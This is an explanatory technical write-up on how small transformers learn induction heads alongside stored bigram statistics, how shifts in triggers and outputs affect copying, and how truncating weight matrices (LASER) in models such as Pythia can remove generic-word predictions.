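Each batch had 512 sequences of 256 tokens, so the model trained on 131,072 tokens per iteration. To see what each matrix had stored, Bietti and colleagues used a memory recall probe. For every intended pair (i, j), they multiplied the trained matrix by the embedding u_i and checked whether the result had a larger dot product with v_j than with any other candidate. The score is the share of pairs that passed this check. It measures only ranking, so a matrix can score 100% with associations too weak to affect the predictions. For W_F, they computed the probabilities it would give by itself and compared them with π_b, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over all current tokens. The divergence between distributions p and q is Σ_j p_j log(p_j/q_j), which is zero only if they are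 identical.

In one set of runs, Bietti and colleagues studied the induction head alone. They removed W_F, used five random triggers, and counted the loss only on output tokens from the trigger's second occurrence onwards. They froze some of the matrices until iteration 300, after about 39 million training tokens.

When Bietti and colleagues froze W_O^2, training W_K^1 and W_K^2 produced no learning. When they trained only W_O^2, leaving the attention matrices random, it learned the right associations, but accuracy stayed poor. Both results agree with the first step of the theorem. The order in which the two attention matrices were learned was less strict. W_K^2 was easier to learn with W_K^1 frozen than W_K^1 was with W_K^2 frozen, yet training them together seemed to help. The researchers suggest that progress in one may improve the gradient for the other.

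W_K^1 learned the associations for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later positions. According to Bietti and colleagues, this is probably because the first-layer head only has to mark the output after a trigger's first occurrence, which usually comes early in the sequence. Later copies of the output add little.

They also checked the first step with finite data. They estimated the averages μ_k and x̄ from batches of 32 sequences and tested whether the differences between them identified the right tokens. A few batches, or tens of thousands of tokens, gave a useful signal, and higher dimensions made the task easier.

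In the runs with W_F and the loss on all tokens, the divergence between W_F and π_b dropped early. The recall probe for W_O^2 also rose quickly at first, but in-context accuracy improved only a little until the model learned the attention matrices too. The model therefore starts to learn W_O^2, one of the induction head's three matrices, at about the same time as W_F, and only the two that direct attention come later.

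Later in training, the probe results for W_O^2 and W_F got slightly worse again, but the model may not have forgotten anything useful. Once the induction head works, W_F may use its output to detect whether a token is a trigger. The W_F probe counts any resulting departure from π_b as an error, even if it improves the predictions.

### How the triggers affect the speed

Bietti and colleagues found that using fewer triggers, rarer triggers, or random triggers instead of fixed ones can slow the learning of the induction head. The settings they compared included one where the only fixed trigger was the most frequent character, and one where the fixed triggers were the sixth to tenth most frequent characters.

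The first two changes probably have the same cause. Only the output tokens train the model to copy, and fewer or rarer triggers leave fewer of them in the data. If output tokens make up 4% of the text instead of 20%, they contribute one-fifth as much to the average gradient. Rare triggers also give the model fewer chances to copy. A trigger with a frequency of 1% occurs on average only 2.6 times in 256 tokens, and no model can predict the output that follows its first occurrence. In these runs, the probes showed slow learning of W_O^2, the matrix that the other two depend on.

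Random triggers mainly slowed learning in the attention matrices. With random triggers, W_K^2 has to store an association for every possible trigger instead of just five, and each association gets a useful gradient only from sequences where its character is a trigger. The probes exaggerate this difference somewhat, since for fixed triggers they test W_K^2 only on those five tokens. Bietti and colleagues present all of these explanations as hypotheses based on the probe curves.

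### Bigram terms in models trained on ordinary text

Bigrams are learned early even without the frozen embeddings or the artificial sequences. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the first steps of training for transformers made of attention layers and an output matrix. All the weights train at once, starting from very small random values. The output matrix converts the final vector into logits, so it corresponds to the output embeddings w_U, not to W_O^2.

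After s steps of size η, the output matrix is approximately sη B, where

B_ij = P(i) (P(j|i) − 1/V)

for a vocabulary of V words. This is the same expression as the first step in Lemma 1. The value matrices grow in proportion to η², and the attention matrices in proportion to η⁴. For five steps with η = 0.005, the coefficients are 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the value matrices and about 0.00000002 for the attention matrices. They multiply different text statistics, so they don't give exact ratios, but the order is clear.

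The powers of η arise for the same reason as the dependencies in the three-step theorem. The gradient for a value matrix contains the output matrix, which is of order η, as a factor. Multiplying by the step size η gives an update of order η². The gradient for an attention matrix contains both the output matrix and a value matrix, so its update is of order η × η² × η = η⁴ once the step size is included.

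The theorem holds only for a very short time, five steps at a step size of 0.005 for a model with three layers and 200 tokens per sequence. Experiments suggest that the approximation lasts much longer. Im and colleagues trained such a model on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a step size of 0.05, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted weights was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, chance level for 3,000 words, to 5.35. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, the relations between tokens also matched the predicted statistics closely in early checkpoints, then gradually diverged from them.

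This is good evidence that gradient descent finds bigram statistics first in realistic models. It is weaker evidence about when induction heads form, because Im and colleagues didn't track that. Their theory also has no feed-forward layer, so the bigrams are stored in the output matrix, whereas the simplified model of 2023 freezes its output embeddings and stores the bigrams in W_F.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, followed the stored bigrams through later training. They searched for a small subset of a language model's weights that still predicts like a bigram model when all the other weights are set to zero. They measured similarity as the correlation between the two models' surprisals (−log p) across tokens. In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork matched a bigram model best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights had an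 estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training, step 143,000.

The bigram table thus kept improving after the model had started to use more of the context. In large models, bigrams come "first" in the sense that they begin to dominate the predictions earlier, but the model is still storing them when it starts to learn other things. One weakness of the method is that the search optimises for bigram predictions, so it can find a bigram subnetwork even in an untrained model, though with a lower correlation. Chang and Bergen also didn't measure induction heads.

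### Whether the early memory helps or delays the induction head

Learning W_F early could help or hinder the induction head. In their proof, Bietti and colleagues argue that once the model has learned the global bigrams, the triggers dominate the remaining loss, which matches the setting of the three-step theorem. In an appendix, they suggest that the induction head may receive little gradient for output tokens that W_F already predicts well.

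The first argument needs a qualification. Once the model has learned the global bigrams, p̂ equals p and the average gradient from ordinary tokens disappears, although their loss stays well above zero because the next character in Shakespeare remains uncertain. The contributions of different tokens add up, so with a fixed step size the triggers contribute as much as before, not more. The stored bigrams could still help if the ordinary tokens would otherwise push the induction head's matrices in the wrong direction. Without W_F, for example, the second-layer head could attend to the current token and store the global bigrams in W_O^2, which would interfere with copying.

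The second argument uses the gradient of the loss on the correct token's logit. After a trigger, this gradient has size 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the output of "e" is a rare successor to which W_F gives a probability of 0.001, the gradient is 0.999, compared with 0.985 for an untrained model, so W_F causes no delay. If the output is a space with a probability of 0.3, the gradient is 0.7. If W_F predicts the output with 98% probability, the gradient is only 0.02, and the induction head learns almost nothing from that token. Outputs drawn uniformly are mostly unlikely successors, so any delay from this effect should be small in the main experiments.

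The probes are consistent with this. W_O^2 and W_K^2 fitted their intended associations better after training with uniform outputs than after training with outputs drawn from π_b, while W_K^1 did about equally well in both cases. Training with outputs from π_b also worked less well when the output tokens changed at test time. But uniform outputs are also more varied, which Bietti and colleagues name as another possible reason for the difference, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

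The clearest evidence that the induction head is delayed comes from a different task. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, mostly drawn from two or three distinct tokens. Each sequence had its own random table of transition probabilities, so there were no global bigrams worth storing. The models first gave every token equal probability, then predicted each token by its frequency in the current sequence, and after a long plateau switched to using that sequence's bigram statistics.

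To test whether the frequency stage was useful, Edelman and colleagues varied the two-token training data. At one extreme, each token was independent of the one before it, so frequencies gave the best possible prediction. At the other, both tokens were about equally common in the long run, so frequencies were useless. Models trained on data where frequencies were useless learned the original task much faster, without a long plateau.

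A calculation for a simplified model suggests why. On the original data, the first gradient step makes the first layer favour the current token most, and the preference falls off quadratically for tokens further back. Combined with nearly uniform weights in the second layer, this gives the frequency solution. The preference disappears if both tokens are equally common, but that change in the data also makes the second layer's first update point more cleanly towards the bigram solution. Part of the gain in speed may therefore come from this clearer update rather than from removing the pull towards the frequency solution. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

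The early solution in their task also differs from W_F, which has its own weights. The early solution uses the same attention weights that later have to form the induction head, so it can keep them at the wrong values. Its closest equivalent in the 2023 model is the stage in which W_O^2 copies from the whole sequence at once. That stage is useful because W_K^2 can't learn until W_O^2 has learned its associations.

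*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which one way of solving a task both helped and obstructed another. The model, a two-layer attention-only transformer, was given two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third to label. One of the first two images always showed the same character as the third. The training set had 12,800 character classes with 20 images each, and each class kept its label throughout. The model could therefore copy the right label from the context or recall it from its weights.

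Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context to test whether the model was copying a label or recalling one it had learned. Early in training, the model answered with the swapped label, so it was copying. Much later, it answered with the label it had learned for the character. Copying came first here, the reverse of the order in the bigram task. Memorising the labels of 12,800 classes is probably much slower than learning a table for 65 characters. The stored strategy still depended partly on the context, because it worked only if the right label was one of the two there.

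The two strategies shared the second layer. In the first layer, the heads attended to the previous token for copying and to their own position for recall. Singh and colleagues tested what this sharing did:

- On data that only copying could solve, a new model stayed on a plateau for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the fixed second layer and output weights of a model that had finished training on the standard data.
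- They repeated this with weights from a model that had trained only on data where copying was useless. Weights taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences still helped. Earlier or later ones didn't.
- When they moved that recall-only model to data that allowed both strategies, copying appeared for a while if the recall strategy was still incomplete. If it was fully formed, copying never appeared.

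They reproduced the main pattern with a small mathematical model, in which gradient descent learns four vectors a, b, c and d with the loss

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α ‖a⊗d‖².

The starred vectors are the targets, and ⊗ forms all products of the vectors' entries. Copying needs a, b and c, and recall needs d, b and c, so progress on b and c helps both. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time, because the first-layer heads can't attend to two places at once. With μ above zero, only recall can bring the loss to zero. In the simulation, d had 160 entries and a had 20, which made recall slower to learn. The model almost learned a, but a returned to zero as the model learned d. With μ = 0, the model kept the faster strategy permanently. Copying also persisted in the transformer when Singh and colleagues made the matching context image identical to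 the third image.

These results don't transfer directly to the global bigrams. In the image task, the stored label is always right during training, so copying can't reduce the loss further once the model has memorized the labels. After a trigger whose output is drawn uniformly, the stored bigram is usually wrong, and the loss stays high until the model copies. W_F and the induction head also share no trainable weights in the simplified model, so they affect each other mainly through the predicted probabilities, and this effect is small when the outputs are unlikely successors.

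None of these papers runs the direct test, which would train the induction head twice on the same sequences with the loss on all tokens, once with W_F fixed at the finished bigram table and once with W_F fixed at zero. Bietti and colleagues removed W_F and the loss on ordinary tokens together, so their freezing experiments can't replace this test. On the present evidence, W_F comes first because it is easier to learn, and a marked delay in learning the induction head is likely only where the stored bigrams already predict the context's answer.

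## What happens when output tokens or triggers change after training

If the stored bigrams already predict most outputs, the induction head has less to learn from those outputs. The model may then do well on its training sequences but fail when a trigger is followed by an unusual output. Bietti and colleagues tested this by changing the output distribution between training and test.

### The experiment with two output distributions

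The simplified model was trained in two ways, both with three random triggers per sequence and 128 dimensions. In one, each trigger's output was drawn uniformly from the 65 characters. In the other, it was drawn from π_b(·|q), the distribution of characters that follow the trigger q in Shakespeare. Each version was tested on both kinds of sequence, and its in-context accuracy was tracked for 500 iterations, or about 66 million training tokens.

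Bigram outputs still differ between sequences. If "e" is a trigger and the program draws "r" for it, "r" follows every "e" in that sequence. In the next sequence, a space may follow every "e". The model therefore needs to copy to get all the answers right. Averaged over many sequences, though, the characters that follow "e" appear in their usual Shakespeare proportions.

The model trained on uniform outputs did well on test sequences with either uniform or bigram outputs. Training on bigram outputs lowered in-context accuracy when the test outputs were uniform. Bietti and colleagues conclude that more diverse training data can improve generalisation with little extra training.

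Switching from bigram to uniform outputs is more severe than the reverse because it creates pairs that the model has never seen. Under uniform training, every character can follow every trigger, so switching to bigram outputs only changes how often each pair occurs. As a simplified example, suppose a trigger has three possible successors in the bigram table, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After the switch to uniform outputs, 95% of draws pick one of the other 62 characters.

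Bigram outputs are also easier to guess. In the simplified row, a model with no induction head gets 70% right by always predicting the most common successor, while the same strategy gets 1.5% on uniform outputs. High accuracy on bigram outputs is therefore weak evidence of copying, and the tests with uniform outputs are a better measure of the induction head.

### How much the stored bigrams leave to learn

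The simplified row allows a rough estimate of how much less the induction head can learn from outputs that W_F already predicts. Bietti and colleagues don't calculate this.

Suppose that W_F has learned the row exactly. Its average loss on outputs drawn from the same row is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80

in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Perfect copying can save no more than this. On uniform outputs, a model that knows it is at a trigger but can't copy has a loss of log 65, or 4.17. With random triggers, the current token doesn't reveal whether it is a trigger, so the model must also reserve probability for the ordinary successors. If 10% of the token's occurrences are as a trigger, the average loss on its outputs before copying is about 6.2. Copying is then worth almost eight times as much per output token as it is with bigram outputs.

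Most letters in Shakespeare have more than three common successors, so the real difference is usually smaller. It is larger for "q" because the next letter is almost always "u".

The gradient differs less between bigram and uniform outputs than the loss does. The gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the probability the model gives that token. This averages 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.46 with bigram outputs and 0.985 with uniform outputs. The gradient with bigram outputs is still about half as large, which should slow the learning of the induction head but not prevent it.

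For rare characters, the number of training examples matters more. When triggers come from π_u and outputs from π_b, a character serves as an output about as often as it occurs in the plays. Over 500 iterations, the program draws 768,000 outputs across 256,000 sequences. A character that makes up 0.05% of the text is the output about 380 times, compared with about 11,800 times under uniform outputs. In the first gradient step on W_O^2, the strength of a token's copying association is proportional to how often it is the right answer. The rare character's association would therefore start about 30 times weaker with outputs from π_b than with uniform outputs.

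The matrices trained on uniform outputs are consistent with this. The associations in W_O^2 were about equally strong for all characters, but those in W_K^2 were weaker for capital letters, which are triggers less often than lower-case letters. Training on bigram outputs would presumably make W_O^2 similarly uneven.

W_O^2 and W_K^2 had poorer recall after bigram training, which also supports this explanation. The triggers came from the same distribution in both cases, so W_K^2 probably did worse because its gradient depends on W_O^2. Bietti and colleagues explain that W_K^1 was hardly affected because the previous-token head is useful at every position, whatever the outputs are.

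### Why bigram training makes one earlier example less convincing

A model with perfect associations could still copy less after training on bigram outputs, because a single earlier pair no longer indicates whether a token is a trigger.

Suppose again that "e" is a trigger in one sequence out of five, and that it has occurred once before, followed by j. If outputs come from π_b, the probability that "e" is a trigger is

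0.2 π_b(j|e) / (0.2 π_b(j|e) + 0.8 π_b(j|e)) = 0.2.

The earlier pair is equally likely under both explanations, so the probability that "e" is a trigger stays at 20%. Suppose j is "x" and π_b(x|e) is 0.001. After the second "e", the best predictor for the training data gives "x" a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.20. A space follows an ordinary "e" 30% of the time, so it gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and is the best prediction. Under uniform outputs, the same evidence would raise the probability that "e" is a trigger to 79%, and the best prediction would be "x".

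If "x" has followed "e" twice, the probability that "e" is a trigger rises to 99.6%, even under bigram outputs. An ideal predictor that assumes bigram outputs would therefore make most of its extra errors at the trigger's second occurrence. These errors matter most for rare triggers, which may occur only two or three times in a sequence.

The calculation also predicts a small disadvantage for uniform training. Suppose the program draws "r" as the output for "e", and π_b(r|e) is 0.1. After one example, a predictor that assumes bigram outputs gives "r" a probability of 0.28 and the space 0.24, so it copies correctly. A predictor that assumes uniform outputs infers from the common pair that "e" is probably an ordinary token, so it predicts a space. A model can make some errors of this kind and still perform well on both test distributions.

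The trained transformer may not follow these rules exactly. It can partly distinguish one example from two, because two matching positions together get more attention than one, unless a single match already gets nearly all the attention.

### How uniform outputs limit the stored suppression

Uniform outputs also change what W_F learns. With random triggers, its row for a token b is a mixture of π_b and the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution has weight ρ, the share of b's occurrences in which b is a trigger, so every character gets a probability of at least ρ/65. For ρ = 0.1, this minimum is about 0.0015, with a logarithm of about −6.5. The most common successor in the simplified row gets a probability of 0.63, with a logarithm of −0.46. The induction head therefore has to overcome a difference of only about 6.0 to make the model predict even the least likely output.

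With bigram outputs, the best row is π_b, and there is no such limit. A pair that never occurs has a probability of zero, so training keeps lowering its logit, but more and more slowly, because the gradient is proportional to the probability the model still gives the pair. Without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, that probability eventually falls in inverse proportion to training time, so training ten times as long lowers its logarithm by about 2.3. The lack of a limit should therefore matter more in long training than in a run of 500 iterations.

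Rare triggers also benefit less from the limit because their ρ is small. With three triggers drawn from π_u, a character that makes up 0.05% of the text is a trigger in roughly 0.15% of sequences. The logarithm of its minimum is about −10.7, so the stored statistics can suppress an unusual output much more strongly after this character than after a common one.

Low diversity has favoured a simpler solution in other tasks too. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) uses a copying task based on that of Bietti and colleagues, but varies the distance between trigger occurrences. A one-layer transformer learned an induction head when the distances were diverse. Otherwise, it learned a rule based on position, which typically failed on new data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that transformers memorise when diversity is low because memorisation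 is faster and reaches a lower loss than generalisation.

### Changing the triggers

The effect of new triggers depends mainly on whether the training triggers were fixed or random. Bietti and colleagues didn't measure accuracy after changing the triggers, but their attention maps indicate what would happen.

The second-layer head trained only on the triggers "a" and "t" ignored other repeated characters, but the one trained with random triggers responded to all repeated characters, even when a sequence's only trigger was "L". The first-layer head always attended to the previous token, so the restriction to "a" and "t" must come from the second layer. The attention maps show individual sequences, so they don't show how often the heads deviated from these patterns.

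Suppose the model trained on "a" and "t" is given a sequence in which "n" is a trigger and "x" is its output. In the constructed solution, W_K^2 has no association for "n", so attention stays spread over the sequence. If "x" is at three of 100 positions, it gets about 3% of the attention. An induction head that would add 10 to the logit of "x" with full attention adds only about 0.3.

W_F has a complete row for "n", however, because "n" was an ordinary token throughout training. If W_F gives "d" a probability of 0.2 and "x" a probability of 0.0001, their logits differ by log 2,000, or 7.6. The model will predict "d" or another common successor, even after many examples of "x".

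Adding the missing association to W_K^2 might not be enough. Since "n" was never a trigger in training, its ρ was zero, and training put no lower limit on the probability of "x" after it. Even if the repaired induction head found the right token, the model could still predict a different one from the stored bigram statistics.

The opposite change causes errors on ordinary tokens. Suppose "a" was always a trigger in training and becomes an ordinary character at test. The model was never trained on the usual successors of "a", so W_F does not store their Shakespeare proportions. At the first "a", the induction head has nothing useful to copy. At later ones, it still copies what followed earlier occurrences. If "n" followed "a" twice and "t" followed it once, the head gives about two-thirds of its attention to the two occurrences of "n" and one-third to "t". The model predicts from these three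 examples, although the plays contain many thousands. In-context accuracy would not reflect these errors because it is measured only on output tokens.

Changing the triggers should do less damage if the model was trained with random triggers, because W_K^2 then has an association for every character that π_q can produce. But these associations differ in strength. Suppose a common trigger gets a score of 10 at the right position and a rare one gets 5, while 200 other positions have scores of zero. The softmax gives the right position 99% of the attention for the common trigger and 43% for the rare one. Both associations would pass a memory recall probe, which measures only their ranking. Accuracy could therefore fall on a test where all the triggers are rare characters, such as capitals, even if every association passed the probe.

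A missing association can also disable the first layer, depending on how the model represents position. In Wang and Sato's design, the first-layer keys contain the distance from the current position, and the queries contain only the token embedding. W_K^1 must therefore connect each token with the distance −1. In the sequence "e x … e", the position of "x" must attend to the preceding "e". If "x" was not in the training data, its embedding has no learned connection with that distance. Wang and Sato note that the induction head does not activate on such out-of-distribution tokens, whereas a model with absolute positions can still attend to the previous token. Even then, a completely new token would have no learned association in W_O^2, so the second layer could attend to it but not reliably raise its logit.

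### A missing association or an outweighed induction head

These failures have two possible causes, which can produce the same wrong prediction. The model may lack an association that copying requires and fall back on the stored bigram, in which case removing the bigram would not produce the right answer. Or the induction head may copy the right token, but the stored bigrams favour another token by a larger difference in log probability than the head adds.

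Suppose "x" followed "e" earlier in the sequence, but the model predicts a space after the next "e". The following measurements would help identify the cause.

| Measurement | Missing association | Outweighed induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer attention to the earlier "x" | Low if W_K^1 or W_K^2 lacks the association; may be high if only W_O^2 lacks it | High |
| What the induction head adds to the logit of "x", compared with other tokens | Little or nothing | Clearly more |
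| Prediction after setting the row for "e" in W_F to zero | Still unreliable | "x" |
| Prediction after strengthening W_O^2 | Still unreliable | "x", if the increase is large enough |

The last two tests need the first two as a check. With the row for "e" at zero, even a tiny advantage makes "x" the top prediction, so a very weak association can look intact. Also, a trained W_F may respond to both the current token and the copied one, so setting all of W_F to zero could remove more than the bigram table.

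One can also test this without access to the weights by using the same output token after different triggers. For example, "u" is common after "q" and rare after "e", but its copying association in W_O^2 is the same in both cases. If copying works after "q" but fails after "e", a missing output association can't be the reason. One would still have to check that W_K^2 matches both triggers equally well, and that the success after "q" isn't just the bigram prediction. Adding an intermediate trigger, after which "u" is possible but not the most common successor, would address the bigram problem.

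The 2023 experiment can't separate errors caused by missing associations from errors caused by an induction head that copies the right token too weakly. It reports accuracy averaged over triggers and outputs, but not the attention weights or logit contributions behind the wrong predictions. The poorer recall in W_O^2 and W_K^2 after bigram training is partial evidence for missing associations, but these recall probes also average over many tokens and don't measure whether an association is strong enough to change the prediction.

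Training a third model on outputs drawn from π_u, regardless of the trigger, would help separate the effect of rare outputs from the effect of outputs that W_F already predicts. Each character would be an output about as often as under π_b, but the trigger would no longer predict the output. If this model did as badly on uniform outputs as the model trained on bigram outputs, the likely cause would be that some characters were outputs too rarely in training. If it did much better, the bigram-trained model more likely did badly because the stored bigrams had left too little for its induction head to learn, or had made a single earlier example too weak as evidence.

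## Where the global associations are stored and what removing them does

If an induction head has copied the right token but a stored bigram outweighs it, removing the bigram should let the model predict the right token. Chen, Bruna and Bietti tested this on a small transformer and several pretrained language models in *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (June 2024; extended version presented at ICLR 2025).

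Chen and colleagues give the example "John gave a book to". The stored statistics favour "the" as the next word, but "Mary" may be a better prediction if the text has mentioned her. They call "to the" a distributional association, which here means the same as a global bigram.

### A trigger with a frequent but uninformative successor

Chen and colleagues use a variant of the 2023 task, with a single fixed trigger q and an output token o drawn uniformly from the 65 characters. They add a 66th token, which they call noise. The token after each q is noise with probability α and o with probability 1 − α, where α is 0.5 in the main experiments. Each sequence ends with q, and the loss covers only the prediction of the token after it.

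With "e" as the trigger, "x" as the output and # as the noise token, a sequence might begin

h e x p r e # t h e x.

The tokens "x" and "#" are equally likely to follow the next "e". The pair "e #" is a global bigram, and "e x" is an in-context bigram.

The transformer had 256 dimensions and two attention layers, each followed by a feed-forward layer with a ReLU (F_1 after the first, F_2 after the second). After training, the model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, which is correct for the training data. Chen and colleagues then tested it with α = 0, so that o was always the right answer. When they removed F_2 without retraining, the probability of o rose to about 0.98.

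The attention layers had therefore already copied o, and F_2 had been holding its probability down, so this is clearly a case of an outweighed induction head rather than a missing association. As a rough estimate, if the other 65 tokens share the remaining 0.02 of probability equally, the logit of o is about 8.1 higher than theirs. F_2 must then add about 8.1 to the noise token's logit to bring it level with o in the full model, assuming it leaves the other logits unchanged.

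The test changes only the noise: the trigger is the same as in training, and the outputs are still drawn uniformly from the same 65 characters. The experiment is therefore causal evidence that a stored association can suppress an available in-context answer, but it doesn't test a shift in triggers or outputs.

F_2 also learned something simpler than a table of bigrams. When Chen and colleagues fed it the embeddings of single tokens, it gave the noise token a high logit for all of them, not only for q. The loss counts only predictions after q, so a general preference for the noise token works as well as a specific association with q.

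Which feed-forward layer stores the noise depends on the architecture. With two ReLU layers, removing F_1 instead of F_2 made the model predict noise with high probability. This may be because the second attention layer reads the output of F_1, so removing F_1 disrupts copying while F_2 still promotes the noise token. When F_1 was a ReLU layer and F_2 a single matrix, removing either one helped, and removing F_1 helped more. When F_1 was a single matrix and F_2 a ReLU layer, only removing F_2 helped.

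In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues compared models with the same total number of parameters on the Shakespeare bigrams. After 100 training steps, the models with a smaller share of their parameters in feed-forward layers had a higher loss.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns the noise first

To explain this division of labour, Chen and colleagues compared gradients at the start of training in a simpler model. This model has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward matrix, W_F, which both add to the logits at the last position. A single matrix replaces the value and output matrices and corresponds to W_O^2, and another replaces the query and key matrices and corresponds to W_K^2.

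All the matrices start at zero, so the model gives each of the N + 1 tokens the same probability and spreads its attention evenly. As in the three-step theorem, W_K^2 gets no gradient while W_O^2 is zero, so only W_F and W_O^2 change in the first step.

The input to W_F is the embedding of the last token, which is always q. One step of size η adds

η (α − 1/(N + 1))

to the association between q and the noise token. For α = 0.5 and N = 65, this is 0.485η. Each of the 65 characters is the right answer in only 0.8% of sequences, so its association with q falls by about 0.0075η.

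The input to W_O^2 is an average over the whole sequence. A typical character makes up about 1/N of it, so the step adds about ηα/N, or 0.0077η, to the association between that character and the noise token. In a new sequence, the input is again an average over characters, so the noise token's logit rises by about 0.0077η in total. At equal step sizes, W_F therefore contributes about 65 times as much as the attention layer to predicting the noise token.

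The gradients are noisy because each batch gives only an estimate of these averages. The estimate for W_F varies only with how often the noise token follows the final q. In a batch of 512 sequences, its typical error is √(0.25/512), or 0.022, which is small compared with 0.485. The estimate for W_O^2 also varies with the mix of characters in each sequence. The variances that Chen and colleagues derive give an error of about 0.0004 for an association with the noise token, which is still small compared with 0.0077.

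For the copying associations, the typical error in one batch is about 0.00014, which is larger than the signal. The association between a character and itself should exceed the one between two different characters by (1 − α)²/N², or 0.00006. A single batch is thus enough to learn that noise follows the trigger, but learning to copy takes several. This fits the experiment, in which the model predicted the noise token with probability close to 1 after about five steps and only then began to learn o.

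Chen and colleagues prove that W_F can reliably predict the noise token after one step on a batch whose size grows only with log N. They prove the same for the attention layer, but only with a batch larger than N, up to logarithmic factors, and a step size about N times as large. This batch size comes from an upper bound that allows for very unusual sequences, so the theorem doesn't prove that attention needs that much data. The factor of N between the two updates is stronger support for the argument.

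The theorem assumes that the vocabulary and the sequences are long, that α doesn't shrink as they grow, and that all embeddings are exactly orthogonal. The experiments don't meet the last condition, because the model has more embeddings than dimensions. The theorem also covers only a linear W_F and a single step. According to a calculation by Chen and colleagues, W_F keeps raising the noise token's logit after that step until the token's probability reaches α. Its logit then exceeds those of the other tokens by log N + log(α/(1 − α)), or about 4.2 for these values.

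The induction head must also avoid copying the noise token, which follows q about half the time in the context. In the trained model, the second-layer head attended to o and largely ignored the noise token. A model trained first on clean sequences attended to every token that followed q, and learned to avoid the noise token only when Chen and colleagues trained it further on noisy sequences. In their constructed solution, W_K^2 has the usual association between q and "preceded by q", plus a negative one between q and the noise token.

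Chen and colleagues prove that W_K^2 learns to direct attention away from the noise token in one step if the data are unlimited and W_F has already learned the noise. According to a calculation in their appendix, this happens because the model still predicts the noise token too rarely at this stage, so attention moves towards tokens that raise the noise token's logit. Through W_O^2, attending to the noise token raises that logit slightly less than attending to other tokens does, because the noise token is rarer in the sequences. They point out that the result would reverse if the noise token were more common than the others. Since "the" is one of the most common words in English, this part of the theory doesn't carry over directly to "to the".

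### Truncating a weight matrix

Removing a whole layer is a crude test in a large language model, where each layer does many things. Layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER, removes only part of one matrix. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced it. The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_i^T,

where the u vectors are orthogonal to one another, the v vectors are too, and the strengths σ_i run from largest to smallest. LASER keeps the k strongest components and deletes the rest, which gives the best possible approximation of W by a matrix of rank k. Like an associative memory, the decomposition is a sum of outer products. However, its vectors come from the matrix as a whole and not from the embeddings of single tokens, so one component can contain parts of many associations.

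Even a frequent bigram can be stored in the weakest components, which LASER removes. Chen and colleagues show why with a small associative memory that has two inputs, 1 and 2. The correct output for each input is the token with the same number, but in training the noise token replaces it with probability α.

If training treats both inputs alike, the matrix has two components. One adds s to the right output's logit and subtracts s from the wrong one's. The other adds 2r to the noise token's logit and subtracts r from both of the others, whatever the input. For input 1, the logits of output 1, output 2 and noise are

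s − r, −s − r, 2r.

The wrong output never occurs, so s keeps growing during training. The noise token must keep its probability of α relative to the right output, so 3r − s stays constant and r approaches s/3. The strengths of the two components are 2s and 2√3 r, or about 1.15s, so the noise component is weaker. Deleting it leaves the logits s, −s and 0, and the probability of noise falls towards zero as s grows.

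Chen and colleagues prove this for two inputs and α between 0.2 and 0.4. With more inputs, the noise was again in the single weakest component. In a transformer without feed-forward layers, truncation helped much less. Keeping 5% of the rank of the first layer's output matrix improved the correct prediction a little, but keeping 1% ruined it.

Sharma and colleagues truncated a single matrix in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, by removing the matrix's weak components. This raised accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Truncating feed-forward matrices hurt performance in early layers and improved it from about layer 20. On the questions that truncation corrected, the full model had often answered "the", "a" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components, the model gave either such common words or a wrong answer of the right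 type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language.

### The experiments on Pythia

Chen and colleagues used LASER to test whether generic words also suppress better answers in Pythia models. The task closest to the small experiment has sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They generated 100 of these with random names, and wrote "a store" to keep "the" out of the context.

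Between training steps 10 and 1,000, Pythia-1B consistently predicted "the" and gave the two names almost the same probability. The correct name began to gain at about step 500. After step 2,000, the model gave it a higher probability than either "the" or the other name. At step 14,000, the correct name was on average 2.3 times as probable as "the". Truncating one matrix in the 11th of the model's 16 feed-forward layers to 0.8% of its rank raised this ratio to 12.3.

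The effect was larger for the prompt "Madrid is located in". At step 14,000, "Spain" was only 0.16 times as probable as "the", but truncating the last feed-forward layer made it 11.3 times as probable. In one comparison, the probability of "Spain" rose from 7.9% to 30%. Truncation changed the logit gap between the right answer and "the" by about 4.3 for this prompt, compared with 1.7 for the names.

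Truncation also lowered the probability of "the" in the final checkpoints of Pythia-410M, on the name task, and of the models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on 20 factual prompts. Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer, matrix and rank for each model and task, so these results show the effect of a well-chosen truncation rather than a typical one.

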